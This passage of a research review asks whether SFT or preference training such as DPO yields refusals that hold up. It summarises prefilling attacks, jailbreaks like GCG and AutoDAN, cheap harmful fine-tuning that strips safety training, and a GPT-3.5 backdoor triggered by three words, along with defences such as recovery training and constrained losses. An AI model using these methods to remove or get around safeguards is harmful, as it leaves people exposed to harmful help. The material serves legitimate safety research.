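Protection was strongest at the prefill lengths the training examples covered. The version trained on at most five harmful tokens resisted a five-token prefill, but a 40-token prefill raised its ASR back to 41.8%. Longer examples generalised better, and the version trained on up to 100 harmful tokens also resisted a 160-token prefill.

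Recovery training also helped against attacks that it didn't imitate. On HEx-PHI, the ASR fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for GCG and from 54.9% to 11.3% for repeated sampling. Code Attack, a jailbreak that presents requests as code, still succeeded 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%. Either the recovery training wasn't deep enough to stop it, or something other than shallowness makes it work.

Harmful fine-tuning also remained effective. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with the 100 harmful examples, this time for 25 passes over the data. The attack success rate was 88.9% for the original model and 55.2% for the model with recovery training. Recovery training reduced harmful answers by a much larger proportion when the fine-tuning data was harmless. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the rate of harmful answers was 23.4% for the original model and 2.1% for the model with recovery training.

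Recovery training almost eliminated successful prefilling attacks, but a fine-tuning attack still produced harmful answers to more than half of the requests. So even if preference training did produce deeper refusals than SFT, they wouldn't necessarily be much harder to remove by fine-tuning.

### Protecting the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues' second remedy leaves the safety training alone and changes the later fine-tuning instead. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every token in the new answers. Their loss multiplies the gradient at each token by a weight:

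w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

Here r is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the original safety-trained model. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely, and β sets how fast it shrinks. They chose a β of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

Suppose fine-tuning has made a token 20 times as likely as it was before. If it is the third token of the answer, the weight is 2/(1 + 400), or 0.005, and training at that position has practically stopped. If it is the thirtieth, the weight is 0.85 and training continues almost as normal. The same kind of fading weight limits DPO, but here it is applied on purpose and to each token separately.

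After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the ASR for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 4.6% with this loss, compared with 88.9% with the ordinary one. For Gemma, it was 1.9% compared with 81.6%. The constraint had to be stronger on the early tokens than on later ones to keep the ASR low and still let the model learn new tasks. With a β of 0.1 at every position, the ASR for Llama was 86.2%. With a β of 2 at every position, the ASR was 0.5%, but after fine-tuning on the mathematics dataset GSM8K, the model solved only 2.1% of the problems, compared with 37.4% when the strong constraint applied only to the early tokens.

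The method also depends on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. Without this warm-up, the ASR after training on the harmful examples was 29.1%. The weight starts at 1, so a few full-sized updates can do damage before the constraint takes effect.

This defence works only if the defender runs the fine-tuning, as a company does when it offers fine-tuning as a service. An attacker who has the weights can use the ordinary loss. Still, holding five positions nearly fixed was enough to preserve refusals, which is evidence about where they are stored. But the later positions could learn almost freely from the harmful answers, and the researchers tested the protected model with plain requests. It might therefore still be easy to attack by prefilling.

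### What the findings imply for RLHF and SFT

Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained with RLHF as well as SFT, but prefilling still got past its refusals. RLHF, at least in the form Meta used, therefore doesn't guarantee that refusals hold later in an answer. This counts against a strong version of the depth hypothesis, in which learning from judgements is enough to make them hold.

The study doesn't establish that SFT and RLHF are equally shallow, because it includes no version of Llama 2 trained with SFT alone. RLHF would look useless if such a version had a five-token ASR of 45%, but fairly helpful if it had one of 65%. The toy case predicts little difference when SFT comes first, but the study doesn't test this.

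The successful repair was a form of SFT. Training on a few hundred requests with delayed refusals achieved what Meta's much larger RLHF programme had not. Lyu and colleagues had a similar result when they trained Llama 2 on delayed refusals. Both results favour the data hypothesis, since the training examples changed while the method remained SFT. However, Meta's safety data and training pipeline weren't public, so Qi and colleagues had to add their examples to a model that had already been through RLHF. The earlier preference training may have made recovery easier to learn.

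### Newer models and longer prefills

Later tests found similar weaknesses in newer models. Bach and colleagues ran a prefilling attack on Qwen-3-8B with 384 harmful prompts and measured an attack success rate of 47.4%. The baseline model reasoned explicitly about safety in 145 of its answers, but 136 of those were still harmful. The reasoning typically came after the harmful content.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the attack success rate on five models with 5 to 25 prefilled tokens. A defence designed mainly for jailbreak prompts reduced the average rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate for Llama3-8B was still 83.5% to 87.5%. Averages over several models can evidently obscure large differences in how deep their safety training goes.

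Much longer prefills can be even more damaging. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes tests on a range of models with prefills of up to 2,500 harmful tokens. As the prefill grew, the refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell to between 0% and 15%. When the experimenters started a new assistant turn after the harmful text, the rate returned to 90% or more. The model had evidently kept the ability to refuse, and in open models a safety signal was still detectable inside the network at every depth.

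These results make it unlikely that shallowness was peculiar to Llama 2. But they provide little evidence about its cause, because the tests don't isolate the effect of any one training stage.

### DPO in stages

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) provide more direct evidence about preference training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B to refuse again after the models had been deliberately edited to remove their built-in refusals. Standard DPO used the preference pairs in random order and kept the same frozen reference model throughout. Their own version trained on easy pairs first and hard ones last, in three stages, and used the model from each stage as the reference for the next. A pair counted as easy if the untrained model's answer was closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the harmful one.

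To measure depth, they compared the log-probability of each token in harmful answers before and after training. They call the drop suppression. Unlike KL divergence, it has a direction, since it is positive only if training made the harmful text less likely. Across 200 rejected answers held out of training, mean suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after staged DPO. This means a typical harmful token became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with staged DPO.

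The figure for standard DPO is interesting in its own right. Ordinary preference training had lowered the probability of harmful text well beyond the first few tokens, as one would expect from a loss that includes the whole rejected answer. Yet these models were still easy to attack by prefilling:

| ASR under prefilling | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 88.2% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
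| Standard DPO | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Staged DPO | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

The mismatch probably arises because suppression is measured on one particular harmful text, and some of the probability that text loses may go to the same content in different words, as Zhao and colleagues feared. Deep suppression therefore differs from the ability to return to a refusal, which recovery examples teach directly.

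Staging may help because it restores DPO's fading gradient. When the current model becomes the new reference, the margin returns to zero and the weight to 0.5. Kumar and colleagues saw the gap between safe and harmful answers jump at each change of reference, which fits this explanation. But resetting the reference can't fully explain the benefit. An earlier staged method that also reset it, but shuffled the pairs within each stage, had a prefilling ASR of 43.0% on Qwen3-8B. Gradually adding harder pairs without any reset did about as well, at 44.6%.

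So preference training can go deeper than it usually does, even without recovery examples. All the trained models in the study learned through DPO, so how preference training compares with SFT remains open. Some of the improvement under prefilling may also reflect better safety in general, since the average rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks with no attack fell from 23.5% with standard DPO to 9.9% with staging.

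The team also found serious problems in two popular preference datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, an automatic judge rated 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe, since "preferred" only means the safer of two answers. In the part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF that they used, the judge rated 87.2% of the rejected answers safe. They removed such pairs before training. Anyone who runs DPO on the raw data is partly training the model to favour harmful answers or avoid safe ones, and could easily underestimate how well preference training teaches refusal.

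### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so a harmful answer may begin hundreds of tokens into the output. Safety training can therefore act at more points in the output, which makes its depth harder to define.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, used shallowness instead of trying to remove it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with GRPO to assess the user's intent, write a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. The KL divergence between the trained and untrained models, given the same instructions, was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded during the reply. Reinforcement learning had moved the critical stretch of text later and made it longer, but the reply still depended on it. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, although training had made replies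 somewhat more resistant to this.

Ma and colleagues trained SFT and DPO models on the same data, but they measured only how safe the models were in multi-turn conversations, not how many tokens deep the safety training went. SFT had the higher average safety score on Llama (75.9% versus 69.4% for DPO), but DPO had the higher score on Qwen (80.2% versus 59.9% for SFT).

Two other sets of measurements might suggest that SFT is the shallower method for reasoning models. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) measures how far STAR-1 and SafeChain, which learned safety by SFT on written examples of safe reasoning, diverge from the base model as they reason. Their divergence was either low throughout or declined steadily. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models with SFT and then GRPO, and report that the divergence of these models stayed high on harmful requests but was low on ordinary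 ones.

The contrast is weak evidence about the methods because the training data differed and Sun and colleagues' reward graded the reasoning as well as the answer. Their other results show that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably make the reasoning safe. They compared several 14-billion-parameter models on a benchmark that scores the safety of reasoning and final answers separately. STAR-1 scored 57.0% for its reasoning, while plain GRPO scored 40.9%, DPO 33.9% and PPO 12.3%. All four scored above 96% for their final answers. With their own reward, Sun and colleagues raised the reasoning score to 76.3%. What the training examples or rewards covered seems to have mattered more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

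### Problems with measuring depth by token

KL divergence carries some information about safety. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines a small Qwen model that learned from a larger model's reasoning. The small model's unsafe answers diverged less from the original model, on average, than its safe ones did, as if it reverted to its earlier behavior when safety failed.

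But Qi and colleagues point out that divergence doesn't show whether a model has become safer, more dangerous or just different in style. For example, Ma and colleagues found that adding their instructions to an untrained model kept its predictions apart from those of the same model without the instructions, from the first token onwards. On Llama, the instructions alone raised the average safety score from 59.9% to either 60.5% or 66.3%, depending on the version. A divergence curve can therefore look deep mainly because the format of the answers has changed.

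Much of the divergence is also unrelated to harmful requests. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), the divergence between Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its base model was 23.4 on harmless prompts and 18.9 on adversarial ones. If it mainly reflected safety training, we'd expect it to be larger on the adversarial prompts. *EOPSA* (2026) sorts the tokens on which a model in safety training differed from its teacher. Tokens that conveyed a judgement about intent or risk, or a change of course, accounted for 48.3% of the total divergence. The rest came from function words and other stylistic differences.

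The effect of position can also be hard to separate from the effect of wording. Some words may diverge strongly wherever they occur, and answers tend to begin with a small set of them. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) splits each word's divergence into the average for the positions where it occurs and a remainder specific to the word. Qi and colleagues don't separate the two in their curves, so some of the early peak could be due to the particular words that open an answer.

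Comparing the heights of the divergence curves for SFT and reinforcement learning could also make SFT's safety training look deeper than it is. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that SFT on mathematics moved models much further from their starting point than reinforcement learning did, on both reasoning and other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues' work on forgetting suggests the same tendency. If this also holds for safety training, an SFT model could have the higher divergence late in an answer and still be worse at recovering from a harmful opening.

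The attack success rate (ASR) at several prefill lengths is a better basis for comparison because it measures whether the model stops giving harmful help. To compare SFT with preference training, researchers would need to measure it in models that learned to refuse from the same requests and refusals.

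## Fine-tuning attacks on released models with different training histories

Released models don't allow a clean comparison, because their developers start from different base models and use different safety data. But they still provide a lot of evidence, since researchers have run harmful fine-tuning on dozens of them since 2023, some trained with SFT alone and many with preference training as well. If preference training made refusals much harder to remove, the models that had it should generally need more harmful fine-tuning before they stop refusing.

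### The 2023 demonstrations

In October and November 2023, four groups reported that a small amount of harmful fine-tuning removes most of a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked eight open models in *Shadow Alignment*. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) attacked models up to the largest Llama 2 in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, and Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) attacked GPT-4 in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*. The table gives two results from the first group, then one from each of the others in the order above.

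| Model | Harmful examples | Reported budget | Harmful requests answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 5 updates to the weights | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | 1 GPU-hour | 0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | not published | under $200 | 5% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4 | 340 | under $245 | 6.8% | 94.9% |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the models, because the research groups used different criteria. The GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B figures include only answers that GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness grade. Zhan and colleagues had a person judge GPT-4's answers to 59 prompts and also counted partly harmful ones. The Yang and Lermen groups mainly checked whether the model refused.

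Zhan and colleagues describe their result as removing RLHF protections, and Qi and colleagues concluded in 2023 that both RLHF and safety fine-tuning make "relatively surface-level changes". But neither group had an SFT-only version of the same model for comparison.

The eight models in *Shadow Alignment* come closer to such a comparison. One of them, Vicuna 1.5, was built from Llama 2, like Llama 2 Chat, but its developers used only SFT, on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Before the attack, the 13-billion-parameter versions answered 8.0% (Vicuna) and 0% (Llama 2 Chat) of 200 harmful questions. After training on 100 harmful examples, they answered 98.5% and 99.5%. The 7-billion-parameter versions answered 99.5% (Vicuna) and 98.5% (Llama 2 Chat) after the attack. These one-point differences amount to two answers each, which is too small to be meaningful.

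After the attack, all eight models answered between 98.0% and 99.5% of the questions, up from between 0% and 25.5% before it. The attack was too strong to reveal any difference in durability. A smaller attack might have revealed one, but Yang and colleagues tried one only on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which answered 93.0% of the questions after fine-tuning on 50 examples.

Attacks have also become much cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that removing a model's safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. With standard methods, removal took five minutes and cost less than $0.50 for Llama 3 8B, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for Llama 3 70B. At these prices, a training method that doubled the cost of an attack would make little difference to someone who has the weights.

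### Three models with different training

In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) chose three open models of about 7 billion parameters to compare different training histories. They describe Llama-2-7B-Chat as trained with SFT and RLHF, Beaver-7B with RLHF only, and Mistral-7B-Instruct with SFT only.

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned each model on two datasets of harmful questions and answers. The weaker dataset comes from *Shadow Alignment*, and the stronger one comes from *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), a study of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Each dataset has 100 examples, and the team also made ten-example versions of both. In some runs they updated all the model's weights, and in others they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They then asked each model 50 harmful questions, used a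 classifier to judge the answers, and averaged the results of three runs.

| ASR (%) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Beaver-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.0 | 40.0 | 64.0 |
| 10 weaker examples, LoRA | 8.0 | 48.0 | 89.3 |
| 10 stronger examples, all weights | 43.3 | 80.0 | 91.3 |
| 10 stronger examples, LoRA | 90.7 | 78.7 | 88.7 |
| 100 stronger examples, LoRA | 88.0 | 86.0 | 92.0 |

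When the three models were fine-tuned with LoRA on ten stronger examples, each looked the most durable on one measure. Llama had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) before fine-tuning, Mistral had the smallest increase, and Beaver had the lowest ASR afterward. ASR rose by 24.7 points for Mistral, 38.7 for Beaver and 88.7 for Llama.

Mistral's small rise mostly reflects how unsafe it already was, since a model that starts at 64% can't rise by more than 36 points. One way to adjust for this is to divide the share of safe answers after the attack by the share before it. By this measure, Beaver retained 36% of its safety, Mistral 31% and Llama 9%. But after an attack with ten weaker examples, Llama retained 94%, Beaver 87% and Mistral 30%. Llama can therefore be the most or the least durable of the three, depending on which ten examples the attacker uses.

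Only the results of the weaker attack seem to support the depth hypothesis. Under that attack, the two models with preference training kept most of their refusals and the one without it didn't. Under the stronger attack, Llama lost a much larger share of its safety than Beaver, despite having more preference training, while Beaver and Mistral lost similar shares. With 100 examples from the stronger attack, the gap between the safest and least safe models shrank from 62 points to 6, which is close to the variation between runs.

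The result also depends on how the attacker updates the weights. With the same ten stronger examples, full fine-tuning raised Llama's ASR to 43.3%, less than half the figure for LoRA. The choice of method made almost no difference for Beaver or Mistral. As a result, Llama's combination of SFT and RLHF looks the most durable under full fine-tuning but the least durable under LoRA.

### Why the two sets of ten examples differ so much

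The weaker examples differ from the stronger ones in more than strength. Llama already gave answers that the classifier labeled unsafe to seven of the ten weaker questions, so training on them did little to counter its refusals. It gave no such answers to the ten stronger questions. Half of the weaker examples were also about subjects that weren't in the test, such as legal opinions and financial advice.

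Gong and colleagues therefore picked ten other examples from the weaker dataset, using only questions that all three models refused. Llama's ASR after the attack rose from 8.0% to 49.3%, although the standard deviation between runs was 22 points. Beaver ended at 50.7% and Mistral at 92.7%. Much of Llama's apparent durability under the original weak attack came from the choice of questions.

The attacks also differed across models. With ten examples and LoRA, the attack made ten passes over the data for Llama, seven for Beaver and two for Mistral. In full fine-tuning, Llama's learning rate was 10 times Beaver's and 100 times Mistral's, but Llama had fewer passes over the data. These settings suggest that the attack was adjusted for each model, so the final ASRs show roughly how successful a well-chosen attack can be, rather than how much of the same training each model can withstand.

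The test's accuracy also limits what these results can show. When people rather than the classifier judged the unattacked models' answers, Beaver's ASR was 44% and Mistral's was 76%. When the classifier judged answers to the full set of 346 questions, the figures were 33.5% and 78.0%. Llama's ASR was at or below 2% throughout. The order of the three starting points is reliable, but the measurements vary too much to establish a five-point gap in retention between Beaver and Mistral.

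### Whether the labels fit the models

Beaver went through SFT and then RLHF, like Llama, so describing it as "RLHF only" is not quite right. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver Model Card* lists its starting point as a reproduction of Stanford's Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. PKU-Alignment's page for that reproduction, *alpaca-7b-reproduced*, lists supervised fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset.

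However, the Alpaca data consist of general instructions and teach little about refusing. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which describes Beaver's training, reports that the Alpaca model gave harmful responses to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. Three rounds of RLHF, with a separate model to score harm, reduced this to 2.45%. Most of Beaver's tendency to refuse therefore probably comes from preference training. But Gong and colleagues attacked version 1.0, from the first round, which helps explain its high starting ASR. A later version would have been a better test of what RLHF can do.

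The label "SFT only" is more misleading, because it suggests that Mistral's developers used SFT to teach the model to refuse. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* calls the model a "quick demonstration" and warns that it has no moderation mechanisms. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that Mistral AI didn't emphasise safety, but argue that the right system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) can activate safe behaviour. Mistral's default prompt lowered its ASR by only 6.7 points. An adversarial system prompt raised Mistral's ASR to 90.0%, about as high as harmful fine-tuning did, but left Llama's at zero. Mistral had few refusals to remove, so its results provide very little evidence about how durable well-taught SFT refusals would be.

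The three models also started from different base models, with Meta's built on Llama 2, Beaver on the original LLaMA, and Mistral's on the company's own model. Meta used a large mixture of preference data, PKU-Alignment used a dataset called BeaverTails, and Mistral AI didn't specify its data. With only one model for each training history, any of these differences could account for the results. Gong and colleagues have good support for their broader conclusion that models with different kinds of safety training are all vulnerable to fine-tuning, but the results don't justify ranking SFT against RLHF.

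A model's starting ASR is also not a reliable measure of how durable its safety is. When the same team attacked three more models with SFT, ASR rose from 2.0% to 89.3% for Llama-2-13B, from 6.0% to 86.0% for Llama-3-8B, and from 30.0% to 80.0% for Qwen-2-7B. Qwen-2-7B was the least safe of the three before the attack and the safest after it. In *Safe LoRA* (2024), a paper on protecting models during fine-tuning, Llama 3 was less safe than Llama 2 before the attack but needed a higher learning rate to lose its safety.

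### Harmless data and attempts at repair

Gong and colleagues also fine-tuned the three models on 1,000 mathematics problems, updating all the weights. The ASR rose from 2% to 10% for Llama, from 40% to 48% for Beaver and from 64% to 90% for Mistral. As with the weaker harmful examples, Llama and Beaver retained about 90% of their safety and Mistral less than 30%. This could mean that preference training protects against mild disturbances, or just that Mistral AI put less effort into safety.

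The team then tried to repair the models with SFT on 1,000 harmful instructions and safe answers. Mistral's ASR fell slightly, to 76.0%, but Llama's rose to 60.7% and Beaver's to 63.3%. Gong and colleagues interpret this as SFT compromising the safety that RLHF had established.

The data may be a better explanation. All three models moved towards a similar ASR despite their different training histories, so the answers they were fine-tuned on may have determined that level. Those answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, where Kumar and colleagues' automatic judge rated most of the preferred answers unsafe. Gong and colleagues used only answers labelled safe, but a harmless answer is not necessarily a refusal, and training on harmless answers that don't refuse may still teach a model to engage with harmful requests.

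In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples, after which 91.8% of its answers were harmful. When they mixed in 100 safety examples, the figure was 23.0%, still well above the original 1.8%. They considered this gap unsurprising because OpenAI had used RLHF to make the model safe, while their own safety training used only SFT. But the model was learning from the 100 harmful examples at the same time, which could explain the gap just as well. They didn't try preference training in place of SFT.

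### Models released in 2025 and tests from 2026

Later models have had far more reinforcement learning than Llama 2, so attacking them helps test whether Llama 2's weakness came from early methods. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues attacked a nearly final version of the model, which had been through extensive reinforcement learning and safety training (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

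One attack on a released model used a further stage of reinforcement learning instead of SFT, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on GPQA, a test of advanced scientific knowledge. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the attacked version did better than human experts.

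Extensive reinforcement learning didn't prevent Wallace and colleagues from removing the model's refusals almost completely through more reinforcement learning with the reward reversed. They considered an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who might also train the model to be more capable in dangerous fields, so their result doesn't show how cheaply someone could remove the refusals.

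In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, published in January 2026, Guo, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned 13 open models on ordinary, harmless questions from the Alpaca dataset. They changed the answers so that each one opened with a refusal phrase and then answered the question normally. This training breaks the link between the phrase and the refusal that usually follows it. Given a harmful request, an attacked model often begins to refuse and then complies.

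They also ran a control on three of the models, using the same kind of data but without refusal phrases. The table gives safety scores on HEx-PHI, where higher is safer.

| Safety score (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92.1 | 99.4 | 90.3 |
| Ordinary harmless data | 79.4 | 92.7 | 67.6 |
| Harmless data with refusal phrases | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.7 |

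The models were 25 points apart after ordinary fine-tuning and less than one point apart after the targeted version. Gong and colleagues also found large differences between models under mild training and almost none under a strong attack. Qwen2-7B was an exception on another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, where it scored 35.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.7% after the targeted version.

Larger and newer models were vulnerable too. On HEx-PHI, the score fell from 95.5% to 58.5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 99.1% to 45.8% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

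Guo and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account of why this works. They treat the model's internal state after a refusal phrase as a weighted mixture:

state = ρ × (refusal part) + (1 − ρ) × (ordinary part)

The refusal part depends only on the phrase, and the ordinary part only on the question. If ρ is close to 1, the state is nearly the same whether the question is harmful or harmless, so learning to continue helpfully after the phrase in one case should carry over to the other. The similarity of the two changes has a proven lower limit, which rises with ρ. The proof depends on the two parts being separable in this way. If they are, a model that relies more heavily on a stock phrase to refuse is easier to attack through that phrase.

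This fits the shortcut hypothesis. It also fits the data hypothesis, since more varied refusals would give the attacker no single phrase to target. It doesn't separate the effects of SFT and preference training, because Guo and colleagues focused on models trained with both.

### Screening by companies that host models

An attack through a company's fine-tuning service tests the service as well as the model. The company may reject the training data, choose the training settings or add safety examples. A failed attack could therefore mean that the refusals are durable, or that the harmful data never reached the model.

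In 2023, OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded to fine-tune GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 gave all of them the highest harmfulness grade when asked to judge them. After Zhan and colleagues reported their attack on GPT-4, OpenAI began to filter some harmful prompts, but the training examples from that attack still passed.

*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* reports that dataset screening blocked the harmful datasets intended for fine-tuning GPT-4. Harmless datasets passed, and fine-tuning on them weakened the model's refusals, raising the average harmfulness of its answers from 1.07 to 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5.

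Some openly harmful data can also pass moderation filters. Gong and colleagues selected ten examples from their stronger dataset that both OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's Llama Guard classified as safe. Fine-tuning on these with LoRA raised the ASR to 65.3% for Llama, 74.0% for Beaver and 90.7% for Mistral. Llama's ASR was 25 points lower than with the original ten examples, so the filters would have weakened the attack but not stopped it.

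A company can also test the model after fine-tuning, but this may not reveal the damage. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 to comply with harmful requests only when they contained three particular words. The model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests without those words and 63.3% with them.

The most recent hosted model in these studies is Google's Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, whose HEx-PHI safety score fell from 97.0% to 52.1% in the attack with refusal phrases. The attack's training data contained nothing harmful for a filter to catch, so the result reflects the model's resistance more directly than the 2023 attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. Guo and colleagues had updated all the weights of the open models but couldn't do so with Gemini, and they used the complete dataset instead of 1,000 examples to compensate. Because Google doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes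 the model, the fact that Gemini's score fell less than gpt-oss-20b's isn't evidence that its refusals are harder to remove.

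## Controlled comparisons under prefilled answers and jailbreak prompts

Training copies of one model with SFT and with DPO removes most of the differences that confound comparisons between released models. Several groups have done this and then attacked the copies without changing their weights. The clearest difference appears under prefilling, where the SFT copies usually resist the attack better, but in most of these experiments the copies were also trained on different examples.

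### SFT and DPO from the same starting model

Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It, which already refused many harmful requests, so the experiment measures what each method adds to existing refusals.

Their training set had 400 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. The original model wrote a refusal to each one, and a copy that the team had jailbroken by fine-tuning wrote a harmful answer. The team checked the answers by hand and added 400 ordinary requests to preserve general ability. Every method used ten passes over the data and the same learning rate.

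| Result (%) | Llama, original | Llama, SFT | Llama, DPO | Gemma, original | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, prefilling | 54.7 | 7.1 | 21.0 | 34.6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| ASR, GCG suffix | 30.7 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 19.0 | 15.6 | 14.8 |
| ASR, AutoDAN | 19.8 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| ASR, multi-turn | 52.1 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 55.4 | 50.5 | 44.6 |
| Refusals on XSTest | 40.9 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 42.2 | 40.0 | 43.8 |
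| HellaSwag accuracy | 57.7 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 53.6 | 51.3 | 47.8 |

The tests used prefills of 3 to 25 tokens on SORRY-Bench requests held out of training. AutoDAN is an automated search that rewrites handmade jailbreak prompts. The multi-turn attack starts with innocent questions and moves towards the harmful request over up to ten turns. XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous, and HellaSwag tests common-sense reasoning.

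Prefilling succeeded three times as often against DPO as against SFT on Llama, and six times as often on Gemma. The other attacks don't show a consistent difference. Under GCG, DPO did better on both models, but by a point or less. The one-point multi-turn gap on Llama comes from a single conversation out of 94. On Gemma, DPO did worse against AutoDAN but better in the multi-turn test.

In Zhao and colleagues' results, the ranking of SFT and DPO depends on the attack. They nonetheless argue that prefilling ASR reliably measures general robustness because the methods rank similarly across attacks. Their GCG and AutoDAN tests were also fairly weak, since they searched for prompts that worked on the original model and reused them on every copy. An attacker who searched against the trained copy itself might do much better.

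DPO also had worse side effects than SFT. It raised over-refusal on both models, while SFT lowered it slightly, and it reduced Gemma's HellaSwag accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 2.3 for SFT. Most of the gain in robustness came during the first pass over the data, and later passes reduced general ability more under DPO than under SFT.

### Which copies learned from recovery examples

The SFT copies in the table learned from recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues trained DPO both with and without such examples but don't specify which version their main results show. If the results are for DPO trained without them, the training data could explain SFT's whole advantage under prefilling.

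An ablation in their appendix addresses this by comparing each method with and without recovery examples. The examples made every method more robust, but DPO benefited less than SFT did. So SFT still seems to have an advantage when both methods learn from recovery examples. The results appear only as curves, so it's unclear how much of the 14-point gap on Llama would remain.

The training settings may also have favoured SFT. Zhao and colleagues set DPO's β to 0.5. At that value, the gradient weight in the earlier toy case would fall to about 0.03 by the time the harmful opening's probability was down to 1%. Their learning rate of 0.00001 is also high for DPO. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a variant of DPO at several learning rates. Raising the rate from 0.000001 to 0.000005 increased the average jailbreak ASR from 0.6% to 6.9% and lowered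 the general-knowledge score from 48.5% to 26.1%. The DPO copies in Zhao and colleagues' study didn't collapse like this, but choosing a rate separately for each method would have made the comparison fairer.

### What DPO changed after a harmful beginning

Zhao and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between each copy and its original model on harmful requests from the training set. SFT with recovery examples changed the model more than DPO did, and the change was spread more evenly through the answer. DPO mostly affected the first few tokens.

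A second measurement is easier to interpret because it was made on the refusals themselves. After a harmful beginning, the DPO copy gave the refusals in the training data a lower probability than the original model did, yet DPO reduced successful prefilling by more than half. It must have done so mainly by making the harmful continuations less likely and shifting some of their probability to other safe text. The theory predicted this side effect of DPO.

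### Combining refusals with rejected answers

The researchers' own objective, DOOR, separates the two jobs that DPO combines. It uses SFT to teach refusals after harmful beginnings and adds a penalty for the harmful answer. For the scam-email request, the loss is:

L = −log π(refusal | request, harmful beginning) − (2/β) × log σ(−β × log[π(email) / π_ref(email)])

The penalty comes from negative preference optimization (NPO), which resembles DPO but uses only rejected answers. The penalty fades as the email becomes less likely, but the push towards the refusal doesn't.

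A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for switching from a harmful answer to a refusal, such as "cannot". Each token's weight is its probability under a DPO-trained model divided by its probability under the reference model, raised to the power of 1/5 in the main experiments, so a token that DPO has made 32 times as likely counts double.

DOOR reduced the prefilling ASR to 5.5% on Llama and 0.9% on Gemma, slightly below SFT's. The difference was larger under GCG, where DOOR's ASR was 9.3% on Llama and 10.6% on Gemma, compared with 14.3% and 15.6% for SFT. W-DOOR lowered the prefilling ASR further, to 3.4% on Llama and 0.5% on Gemma, and had the lowest multi-turn ASR of the methods trained in the study. But its over-refusal rate was 44.0% on both models, higher than SFT's.

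These results support training with rejected answers more than the DPO results do. Rejected answers added some robustness, provided that another part of the loss kept training the model on what to write instead.

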